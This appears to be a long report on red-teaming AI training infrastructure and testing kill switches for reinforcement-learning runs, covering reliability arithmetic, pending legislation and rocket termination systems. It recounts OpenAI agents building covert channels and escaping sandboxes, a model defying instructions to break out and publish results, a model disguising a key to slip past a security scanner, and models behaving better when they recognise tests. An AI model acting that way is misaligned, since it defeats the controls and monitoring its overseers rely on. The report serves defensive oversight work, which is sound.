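Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI built isolated copies of its research infrastructure and set teams of AI agents to attack them. The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal frontier model. Working in parallel and cooperating, they tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

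OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. This rightly favours the attacker, because if a well-informed attacker fails, a less informed one of equal skill will probably fail too.

In some tests, the red team assumed that the agent had already escaped its sandbox, got past the monitors and taken full control of its host machine. They then tested whether it could still reach the internet. This is the best way to test an outer barrier, because in an ordinary test the inner barriers may stop every attack before it gets that far.

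The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. Suppose the example run's developer used 300 billion tokens in a similar exercise, with a model the same size as the one in training. At the rates used earlier, that would take 2.4e23 FLOP and cost about $420,000, compared with $125 million for pre-training. The actual cost would be higher because agents use chips less efficiently and engineers have to build the copies, but a frontier developer could probably still afford the test.

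OpenAI groups the findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication across isolated tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had pointed the agents to a channel or given them a protocol in most of the communication tests, and most of the channels were slow and hard for models to exploit. These results show that the channels exist, but not that an agent busy with a programming task would discover one unprompted. A later model may need fewer hints.

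Business Standard reports that OpenAI patched its own systems and told vendors what the agents had found. Red-teaming by OpenAI's strongest models is now part of the safety cases that determine whether training and evaluation go ahead.

The attacks need to be continuous, as OpenAI says they now are, because the attacking agents are only as good as today's models. The run may produce a better model, and OpenAI expects future models to find vulnerabilities that nobody knows about yet. The copy that the agents attack can also differ from the original. If an engineer mistypes a setting on the live cluster the day after the team builds the copy, agents could attack the copy for a year without finding the mistake. The "version" in a red-team entry should therefore include the date of the copy and a comparison of its settings with those of the live cluster.

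### A model that outlasted its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that did things its evaluations had not caught. OpenAI had designed the model, which was behind its disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, to work alone for very long periods. The unexpected behavior appeared after the company had evaluated the model and given a limited group of employees monitored access.

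In one case, researchers asked the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to improve the training of a small language model. They told it to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the results. Earlier models had hit the same barrier and given up.

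An old test of a sandbox may overstate its strength. In this case, earlier models failed to get past the barrier partly because they stopped making attempts, so their failures were weak evidence that it was strong.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its access key to avoid detection. It wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was bypassing the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a monitor that checked one action at a time could miss the plan.

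OpenAI withdrew access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember instructions over long stretches of work and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion.

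A red-team result applies to the setting where the testers obtained it. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents. Those agents were taking a hacking evaluation, so the good news about employees' use of the long-running model did not apply to them.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for withdrawing the model and publishing the details, but objects to the remedy. He argues that if a model will break restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task, patching failures one by one leaves the cause in place while the model gets better at evading the patches. The criticism is somewhat harsh, because OpenAI did try to change the model's behaviour as well as catch it, but it is still a good reason to be strict about marking a finding "closed". Repeating the original attack shows only that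 the patch works against that attack, so testers should also try several variations. The entry should record the suspected cause and whether anyone has dealt with it.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a sandbox has one serious flaw, and each tester has a 2% chance of finding it on any given day. The chance of missing it for a day is 98%. If the days are independent, the chance of finding it within 100 tester-days is

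1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

That figure is the chance of finding a flaw if one exists. The reader of a clean report wants to know how likely it is that a flaw remains, which also depends on how likely a flaw was to begin with. After 100 days without a finding, a starting chance of 50% falls to 12%, but a starting chance of 90% falls only to 54%. The higher starting figure is more realistic for a service that no one has attacked before, because OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost every service they attacked.

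The testers may also share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the flaw is a kind nobody on the team would think of, perhaps because they all specialise in web traffic rather than DNS. The chance of finding it in 100 days is then 70% of 87%, or 61%. Even unlimited testing days would raise that only to 70%.

Adding a different team helps more than giving the same team more time. For the same total effort, two teams with independent blind spots, each spending 50 tester-days, would have a 69% chance of finding the flaw. With 500 days each, their chance would rise to 91%, while a single team's would still be 70% after 1,000 days.

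| Effort | No blind spots | One team, 30% blind spot | Two teams, independent 30% blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tester-days | 87% | 61% | 69% |
| 1,000 tester-days | Nearly 100% | 70% | 91% |

Real teams fall somewhere in between, because people who trained in the same field tend to overlook the same things. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case. A thousand copies can try a thousand variations of an idea, but if the model never has the right idea, adding copies won't supply it. OpenAI's use of more than one model helps a little, though models from one company probably share much of their training.

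The 2% is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody knows the true rate for an undiscovered flaw. A developer can estimate it roughly by planting known flaws in a copy of the sandbox without telling the testers. If the testers find one of ten planted flaws in 50 tester-days, the rate is far below 2%, and their failure to find other flaws is very weak evidence that none exist. The planted flaws have to resemble real ones, which is difficult because whoever plants them also has blind spots.

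### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike a sandbox, a model may behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found evidence that recognizing a test made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. Both models are several generations old, and their rates don't indicate how a current model would behave. Test recognition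 is likely to become a harder problem as models get better at detecting details of their surroundings.

A model that recognises tests can make red-team results much less informative. If a checkpoint makes 10,000 test attempts without misbehaving, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate of misbehaviour is below 0.03%. But if it recognised 90% of the attempts as tests and behaved well in those because of that, only 1,000 attempts show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The testers can then conclude only that its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is below 0.3%. They may not know which 1,000 attempts these are, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

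The problem is smaller for a training run in one respect, because RL tasks already look like tests. If testers put a checkpoint in an exact copy of the RL environment, the model sees much the same thing in both places, so the result should carry over to the run better than it would to customers' use of the model. A model that recognises a test may still behave badly, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

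Evaluation awareness also matters less when testers order a model to attack something, as OpenAI did in October, because they are measuring what the model can do rather than what it chooses to do. The model could still hold back deliberately, so a model's failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. A red-team entry should distinguish attacks that testers ordered from misbehaviour that they waited for. When testers waited for misbehaviour, the entry should give the share of attempts in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test, as a minimum estimate of how often it recognised one.

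### The example run's red-team entry

Before pre-training, the entry has only two targets: the store that holds the weights, and the 14 people with access to it. Testers tried to copy a dummy checkpoint out of the cluster, both by breaking in and by tricking staff. The entry for the RL stage is longer:

| Target and version | Testers and access | Effort | Status on May 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model, as released | Outside firm; safeguards on, then off | 60 tester-days | Done, findings open: hides errors in some long tasks |
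| Checkpoint from the short RL run | Three staff from outside the training team; full access; reasoning mentioned a test in 22% of attempts | 15 tester-days | Done, findings open: twice tried to read files outside its folder |
| Sandbox and five shared services, as of May 12 | Three staff security engineers with source code and settings; ten outside testers and agents running the previous model join on May 15 | 3 of 100 tester-days; none of 300 billion tokens | Under way, due May 25. One finding so far: attempts share processors |
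| RL tasks and graders | Agents and staff, with the graders' code | Agents read all 100,000 tasks; people read 500 | Done, findings open: team has repaired 212 flawed tasks; testers have yet to recheck 40 |
| Staff on call | Two outside testers, unannounced | None yet | Planned: false alert by May 22 |
| RL checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 100% of the stage | Same testers as for the sandbox | None yet | Planned: two days for each checkpoint |

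The sandbox row is the most uncomfortable one. The engineers attacked the services in April, but that work became void when the team changed the environment. They have since spent one day each on the current version. By the earlier formula, three tester-days have a 6% chance of finding a flaw that one tester has a 2% chance of finding in a day. The May 13 containment entry is accurate, but the evidence behind it is still thin. The three people with vetoes over the run should see both facts before they make their new decision.

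While the testers spend two days attacking the 25% checkpoint, the run makes another 22 million attempts. Pausing all 50,000 chips until they finish would cost $3 million a day. A sensible compromise is to pause the run at each checkpoint for the few hours it takes to repeat the hacking tasks, and to let the longer attack continue during training. If a checkpoint solves more than 50% of the hacking tasks, the sandbox row becomes void, because its testers and their agents tested barriers meant for a weaker model.

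The entry separately lists three things that have no row because nobody plans to test them: attacks longer than 200,000 tokens, a break-in at the building, and collusion between two of the 31 people who can approve a copy of the weights. The head of safety signs for these omissions as well as for the open findings. Leaving out collusion is hard to defend, because a tester could ask two of those people to approve a copy and see whether they do.

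## Test the kill switch

The example run's kill switch has passed one live test, the 512-chip rehearsal on March 3. The test job had no agents. That was good enough for pre-training, but the result lapsed when an outside connection was added on April 20. Before RL training starts, the developer needs to decide what the switch should stop and then test it again.

### Everything the run has started

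In pre-training, the switch mainly has to stop the processes that read the data and adjust the weights. In an RL run, it also has to stop the model copies and the sandboxes. If an engineer stops only the training processes, the agents keep working. If the engineer stops only the model copies, the agents can't choose new steps, but programs they have already started keep running.

OpenAI's Control Room acts on the model copies by blocking any further output to a terminated job. From that description, it wouldn't by itself stop a program already running in a sandbox, though OpenAI may have other controls for that. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. Agents in a training run shouldn't be making payments, but one might have scheduled a job for midnight.

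A stopped job can also restart by itself. If each chip fails on average once every five years, a cluster of 50,000 chips has more than one failure an hour, so developers use software that restarts failed jobs automatically. Unless someone marks the stop as deliberate, this software treats it as another crash and restarts the job.

| Target | How it can outlast a stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
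| Training processes | The scheduler restarts them from the last checkpoint | Stop them and block the run's identity number |
| Model copies writing attempts | They finish requests they have already accepted | Refuse new requests and cancel those in progress |
| Sandboxes | Programs keep running without the model | Freeze or shut down the virtual machines |
| Work on other machines | An agent started it through a shared service | Trace it through the service's logs and stop it there |
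| Credentials | A copied key still works elsewhere | Revoke the keys and end open sessions |
| Network paths | A new rule may leave existing connections open | Drop existing connections and block new ones |
| Queued jobs | They start after everyone has gone home | Empty the run's queues and disable restarts |

The "full shutdown" in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the first two rows, but it didn't mention programs that the model had started.

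The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, goes further in interim advice published on August 20, 2026. It wants organisations to be able to halt agents immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may require restricting network access and cutting the link between the agents and the infrastructure that runs the model, as well as stopping the AI process. The NCSC also advises separating the machines that execute agents' commands from those that run the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. This makes agents easier to stop, because an engineer can cut the link between the two groups of machines in one place.

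The NCSC wrote this for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy, and an RL run does that. But it matters where the network is cut. On the NCSC's four-level scale for network restrictions, the strictest level has no external network and a locally hosted model. Closing the outer network at that level wouldn't affect the agents, because they and the model are both inside it. The example run's sandboxes are already closed to the outside, so its kill switch has to cut the internal link.

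### Cut the power, stop in order, or pause

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop for factory machinery. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. The fastest stop isn't always the safest, because a robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding.

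Cutting power to a training cluster stops the run even if the software is compromised. The developer loses all training since the last checkpoint. If the example run saves a checkpoint every hour, that is up to $125,000 of computing. Investigators also lose whatever was in the sandboxes' memory. Anything an agent has started outside the cluster keeps running.

A controlled stop saves the run's state before removing power. To resume exactly where it left off, the training software needs the weights and several other numbers it keeps for each weight. Together these take up 14 bytes per weight, or 28 terabytes for the example model's 2 trillion weights. Saving that much takes almost five minutes on storage that accepts 100 gigabytes a second. The agents shouldn't be able to act during that time, so the engineer should first cut them off from the model and freeze their virtual machines, then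 save the checkpoint and copies of the frozen machines, and remove power last.

A pause keeps everything in memory, so the run can resume within seconds. This suits a doubtful alert about a single agent. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model pauses the session and alerts the user to examine it. A pause offers limited protection in an emergency because keys remain valid, programs may continue unless someone freezes the machine, and an agent that was halfway through a break-in still has its plan when it resumes.

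### An hour is a long time for an agent

Someone has to decide to use a kill switch, so the time it takes to notice a problem matters as much as the speed of the switch. OpenAI has published more about this than most developers.

OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to other models, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can then read the entire record. In August 2026, OpenAI required this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had previously focused on the frontier RL runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and some runs with tools had no such monitoring.

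OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Including Control Room's 35 seconds, this allows about an hour between detection and the stop. The total time from the agent's action to the stop could be longer, since the monitoring may not detect the activity immediately.

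Suppose 1,200 agents, the number that shared a message board in July, each take one action every 10 seconds:

1,200 × 360 = 432,000 actions in an hour

The rate is an assumption, and real agents sometimes wait minutes for a program to finish. Most of the actions would probably be harmless. But nobody can read 432,000 log entries during an emergency, so the search for leftovers has to be largely automatic.

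The example run is much larger. It produces 10 trillion tokens in 18.5 days, or about 6.3 million a second. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, 125,000 agents are working at any moment, and at the same rate they take 45 million actions an hour.

OpenAI's replay of the July incident suggests that an hour would have been fast enough then. Even if staff had used their full half-hour after the alert, they would have stopped the agents more than 29 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. But that attack was slow, and an agent that had already found a working password could do its damage in the first few minutes. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an NCSC statement in August that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough.

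The September DNS incident is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew it was coming. Business Today reported that a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, while the run was still going. In that time, 1,200 agents at the assumed rate would take 129,600 actions. Business Today did not report when the run was stopped, so the 18 minutes measure only how quickly someone began reviewing the alert.

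The example run sets its limits with these figures in mind:

| Step | OpenAI's published figure | Example run's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring picks up a problem, then issues an alert | Target of 30 minutes; within 15 in September | 15 minutes |
| Staff decide whether to stop | 30 minutes; in September a person started work after 3 | 15 minutes |
| Last action by an agent after the order | At most 35 seconds to cut off the model's output | 60 seconds |
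| Staff finish the search for leftovers | None known | 30 minutes |

This allows 31 minutes before the agents stop, or 223,200 actions by 1,200 of them.

Pausing the whole run at every alert and investigating afterwards would save the developer 15 of those minutes, but the example run would never finish. Its monitor raises more than 100 false alarms a day, and at 15 minutes each, the pauses would add up to more than 24 hours a day. Pausing only the suspicious attempt is much cheaper, because an average attempt uses less than 30 cents of computing. The software should do that automatically and leave the decision about the whole run to the engineer on call.

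### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

No American law in force sets time limits like these. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a system's inference, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider milder measures too, such as slowing the system's output, reducing its compute or moving its users to an earlier version.

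Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any emergency order; officials would have no switch of their own. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and operating records, and confirm that it had complied. The duty to preserve records is a good reason to prefer a controlled stop to a power cut.

The list of required abilities leaves large gaps when applied to a training run. In RL, the model copies that write attempts are doing inference, so stopping inference would stop the agents from making new decisions. Pre-training has no users and doesn't use inference, so only "shut down" could apply to it, and the bill doesn't define that term. The bill also doesn't mention stolen credentials, queued jobs or programs that an agent has left running.

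The bill probably would not cover a model in training. A covered company must offer the system to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The example model has no customers or revenue. A company that already sells an older model might be covered because of that model, and someone could argue that it must then be able to stop its other systems too. But the definition ties both availability and revenue to "such technology", which favours the narrower reading.

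The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market cloud prices. The example run's pre-training exceeds that threshold at $2.50 per chip-hour, but not at $2, when it costs exactly $100 million. Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so it might be able to cover training runs later.

An emergency order requires a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. The incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill defines red-teaming but not "structured testing". According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill addresses problems caused by the July incident. But OpenAI's agents were taking an internal evaluation at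 the time, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports alongside the exclusion. A government lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's servers is no longer part of a test. An RL run is even harder to classify, since it consists of tasks and graders but its purpose is training.

There is also no express duty to test the switch. Officials would verify compliance with an order only after the company said it had complied, so the first full test might be a real emergency. A technical defect wouldn't count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it, which is longer than the example run's whole RL stage of 18.5 days.

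In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the law could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and doing no more. He also doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. His first objection is fair if companies can meet the requirement on paper, but requiring them to file timed test results would partly answer it.

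Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of November 26, 2026. Lieu, one of its two sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in AI legislation but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a divided government.

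Of the rival bills, the FRONTIER Act applies most clearly to training. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI *development* if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power wouldn't depend on whether the model had customers. The bill was before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, when its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

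Other bills have made little progress. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on September 16, and that a House member introduced a bill with the same name eight days later. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents. Gulf News reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered experts to prepare recommendations that include emergency shutoffs and independent checks of whether they work. Those checks are closer to what the kill-switch field requires than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act.

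### Four tests

ITPro reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Most respondents weren't AI developers, and Kiteworks is a data security software company, but the figure suggests that a developer shouldn't assume someone has already tested the switch.

The example run's developer uses four tests, starting with the cheapest:

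| Test | Who gives the order | What the timer measures | How staff search for leftovers | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Engineer on call, in a discussion | Time to reach a decision | They name the person and tool for each target | A target without an owner, or an owner without access |
| Live test on 512 chips | Engineer on call, at an agreed time | Order to last action; order to end of search | Automatic search for 12 planted leftovers | An action after 60 seconds, a missed leftover or a restart |
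| Live test on all 50,000 chips | A different engineer on call | The same, plus time to save a checkpoint | The same, with 200 planted leftovers | The same, or a checkpoint that won't load |
| Unannounced repeat | Whoever is on call | Alert to order, last action and end of search | The same, with new kinds of leftovers | The same, or more than 15 minutes before the order |

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an emergency, which is an easy way to find out whether an incident plan makes sense. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that earlier NCSC guidance recommends that organisations' incident plans cover loss of control. In the scenario for the example run's exercise on May 15, an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday shows that agents are passing messages through the metrics server. The engineer on call knows how to stop the model copies, but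 only the six cloud administrators can revoke keys, and none of them is on call on Sundays. The developer therefore gives the engineer a way to revoke all of the run's keys but not to issue new ones. It also decides that one person can stop the run but two must approve a restart.

In the live tests, simple scripts stand in for the agents. Using the checkpoint would be reckless, because it solves 31% of the hacking tasks and nobody has yet shown that the switch works. The model copies still run, but their output isn't sent anywhere. The scripts plant leftovers such as a background program, a copied key, an open connection and a job that starts ten minutes later. The people who search for these leftovers don't know what the scripts planted.

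The timer should rely on logs from systems that the order doesn't stop, such as the network gateway and the package store. A sandbox that stops sending log entries may still be running and have only lost its connection to the log collector.

In the small test on May 18, the last action comes 38 seconds after the order, but staff find only 11 of the 12 leftovers. The twelfth is a job the scheduler restarted. The team changes the scheduler and passes the test two days later.

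The small test can't replace the large one, because a stop may take longer as the cluster grows. At eight chips per machine, 512 chips fill 64 machines and 50,000 fill 6,250. Suppose the software takes nine seconds to prepare and then contacts the machines one after another, at half a second each. It would stop the small job in 41 seconds, the same time as on March 3, but would take 52 minutes to stop the full cluster. Software that contacts all the machines at once might take 41 seconds for both.

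A full two-hour test on the cluster costs $250,000, or 0.2% of the cost of pre-training. It has to happen before compute is released, so the team that controls the hardware books the cluster just for the test. In the May 26 test, the last action comes more than four minutes after the order because the system for revoking keys falls behind on 125,000 separate requests. The engineers change it to cancel all the run's keys with one instruction. When they repeat the test on May 28, the last action comes after 54 seconds, and staff find all 200 leftovers in 24 minutes.

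Unannounced tests mainly check how people respond. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run agents during office hours and extend their work to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective, according to Turner. The same order makes sense for tests of the switch. The red team has planned to send a false alert at some point before May 22. It arrives at 3:10 a.m. on May 21, while a small rehearsal job is running. The engineer on call acknowledges it within four minutes but takes 22 minutes to order the stop, having spent most of that time trying to reach the head of research. The software then works as intended. The developer rewrites the instructions to say that the engineer can order a stop without anyone's approval.

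During the RL stage, the developer can schedule an unannounced stop just after the software saves a checkpoint. Stopping then loses little training, and half an hour of idle chips costs $62,500. Staff should also practise the restart, since Gulf News warns that resuming before checking scheduled work and unfinished transactions could let unresolved problems continue.

The kill-switch entry for RL training gives the latest results and keeps the failures:

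| Entry | Kill-switch verification before RL training |
|---|---|
| Claim | On May 28 the engineer on call stopped a full-size rehearsal. The last action came 54 seconds after the order, and staff finished the search for leftovers after 24 minutes |
| Scope | 50,000 chips, 125,000 scripted agents, five shared services, 200 planted leftovers. Excludes the test cluster and copies of the model that staff use |
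| Evidence | Gateway, package store and scheduler logs; list of planted leftovers; checkpoint saved in 4 minutes 50 seconds and loaded again |
| Earlier failures | May 18: a job restarted. May 21: the order came 7 minutes late. May 26: the last action came after more than 4 minutes |
| Tester | An engineer on call gave the order; a security engineer from outside the training team timed it |
| Signatory | Head of safety, who can stop the run |
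| Date | May 28, 10:00 a.m. |
| Void if | The run uses more than 50,000 chips, anyone changes the scheduler, key system or shared services, or someone joins the on-call rota without having practised a stop |

The May 21 failure is only partly resolved. The new instructions should solve the problem, but nobody has followed them at night, and the May 28 test took place in the morning, when everyone expected it. The entry therefore schedules another unannounced test for the first week of RL training, between midnight and 5 a.m.

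## What a passed kill-switch test does and does not establish

On May 28 the example run's kill switch stopped 125,000 scripted agents on 50,000 chips, and the last action came 54 seconds after the order. The test shows only that the switch stopped that job, on that hardware and software, that morning, when an engineer who expected the test gave the order. The people who must decide on RL training want to know whether the switch will also stop unscripted agents in the middle of the night in June. More tests can partly answer that question.

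### How many passes are enough?

Engineers often rate emergency equipment by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this measure suitable for systems that act only when another system gets into a dangerous state, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. A kill switch is a system of this kind.

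Suppose the switch fails on demand with probability p. If the tests are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have given such a run of passes less than a 5% chance. The highest failure rate that remains is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table applies this to the example run, assuming that every test takes two hours.

| Passes in a row, no failures | Failure rate could still be | Cost on 50,000 chips | Cost on 512 chips |
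|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $250,000 | $2,600 |
| 20 | 13.9% | $5 million | $51,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $15 million | $151,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $75 million | $765,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $749 million | $7.7 million |

A switch that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have had a 5% chance of passing on May 28. Nobody thinks the switch is that bad, but their confidence comes from knowing how the engineers built it. Littlewood and Strigini show how much conclusions from testing depend on such prior beliefs. In one of their examples, someone tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim that it will probably run for a million hours before it fails. They essentially have to believe the claim before the test starts.

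The paper also gives a formula for an observer with no prior opinion. After n successes in n trials, the expected chance of success on the next trial is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The paper applies this to methods of developing software, but the arithmetic is the same for a kill switch. The expected chance of passing the next test is 67% after one pass and 95% after 20.

The example run's earlier passes add little because the team has changed the switch since then. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time without trouble seems to be the only way to become confident in the repair. By that standard, the count of passes restarted when the engineers changed how the system revokes keys, and the May 28 pass is the only one since.

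The failures in May were probably also the easy ones to find. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up before faults that cause rare ones. In the test data Littlewood and Strigini analyse from a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Full-size tests are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, and 2,995 of them would occupy the cluster for eight months. The developer therefore runs 59 small tests on May 29 and 30, six at a time, for $151,000. The switch passes them all, so its failure rate on a 512-chip job is probably below 5%.

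That figure doesn't apply to the full cluster. A 512-chip job with the same number of agents per chip has only 1,280 agents, so the key system that was too slow on May 26 would have cleared their requests in under three seconds.

The 59 tests also have to differ from one another. Software fails when particular circumstances expose a design mistake, not because it wears out, so testers would learn little more from 59 identical tests than from one. They vary the hour, the engineer, the load on the cluster and the kinds of leftovers, and they start some tests with broken machines. Even so, the 5% applies only to emergencies that resemble the ones they thought of.

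A single test can contain many trials of one part of the procedure. Staff found all 200 planted leftovers on May 28, which puts the rate of missed leftovers below 1.5% if each was a separate trial. If a real incident left 10,000 leftovers, the search could still miss about 150. The 125,000 stopped agents don't count as separate trials, because a single instruction cancelled all their keys and any failure of that instruction would have affected every agent.

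The record should also include how long the shutdown took, because "passed" alone doesn't show how close the result was to the limit. A pass in 54 seconds against a limit of 60 leaves little margin if a later shutdown is slower.

### When two layers fail together

The example run has two ways to stop its agents. The software can block their requests to the model copies, and the engineer can cut the internal link between the model copies and the sandboxes. Suppose each method fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both methods fail 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 emergencies.

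Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components at once. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, add that the components also need something that couples them, so that the cause can reach them all. The beta factor is the share of each component's failures that the others have in common with it. If it is a tenth here, the chance that both methods fail is about

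0.1 × 5% + (0.9 × 5%)² = 0.5% + 0.2% = 0.7%

This is almost three times the figure for independent layers. Improving the layers separately increases that ratio. With each layer failing only 1% of the time, both would fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent, and 0.11% of the time, about 11 times as often, if a tenth of each layer's failures came from a shared cause. Adding a third layer with the same shared cause to the original two would only reduce the joint failure rate from 0.7% to 0.5%.

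The tenth is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for kill switches. It would be unwise to assume zero just because different teams built the two layers. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, an overloaded cluster might delay both layers of a kill switch, the refusals and the network change. Agents can cause the overload themselves, as they did when they brought down OpenAI's package store in July.

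In the example run, both methods accept orders only from someone logged in through the same identity service. The service was working on May 28 and during all 59 small tests, so no earlier test could reveal that an outage would block both methods. On May 31 the testers turn the service off during a 512-chip rehearsal. The engineer on call can't log in to either system, and the scripted agents keep running until a technician cuts the power to their machines nine minutes later.

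### What rocket operators have to show

Rockets carry a flight termination system, which is similar to a kill switch. The system, usually a set of explosive charges, destroys a rocket that has gone off course. It may never be needed, but if it is, it has to work the first time.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight safety system analysis* (2011), American launch operators had to demonstrate a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Showing that by testing alone would take 2,995 firings without a failure. Nobody can blow up that many rockets, so the rule called for an analysis that drew on the reliability of the parts. The analysis also had to cover:

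- single causes that could disable a component and its backup together
- functions that operators don't or can't test
- faults in other systems that could disable the termination system
- mistakes in software, test equipment and procedures, and by people
- the risk that destroying one stage cuts the wiring to the others before their own destruction has begun

An AI developer could use almost the same list. In a training cluster, the counterpart of the last item is an engineer cutting the internal network before the order to freeze has reached every virtual machine, which leaves some programs running.

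The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts lower reliability where a failure would endanger fewer people. Draft guidance in the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) describes a lower tier that requires a reliability of 0.900, again at 95% confidence. For the example run, this would take 29 full-size passes and cost $7.25 million, or about 6% of the cost of pre-training. Tiers would suit AI training runs too, because a pre-training run with no agents doesn't need as reliable a switch as an RL run.

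The draft also counts destroying a healthy rocket as a failure. It requires the operator to assign zero reliability to a termination system that can't survive the conditions in which it may have to act. By that rule, the example run's software stop has zero reliability in an emergency that disables the identity service, however many ordinary tests it has passed.

In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship went off course on its first full test flight, and its termination system automatically issued the destruct command. The rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay" (FAA, 2023). SpaceX said that all the detonators fired as expected, but O'Callaghan reports in *Aerospace America* that the rocket tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds. Elon Musk said that the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord and that the denser air lower down had probably helped to destroy it.

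An engineer could truthfully have written "command issued, all detonators fired" about a system that had failed. The parts worked, but apparently the explosion was too weak for a rocket of that size. Littlewood and Strigini point out that reliability figures built up from parts have this weakness because they assume the design is right. For a kill switch, a message confirming that the software received the order is equivalent to the detonators firing, so the example run times the agents' last action instead.

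### What more tests can't show

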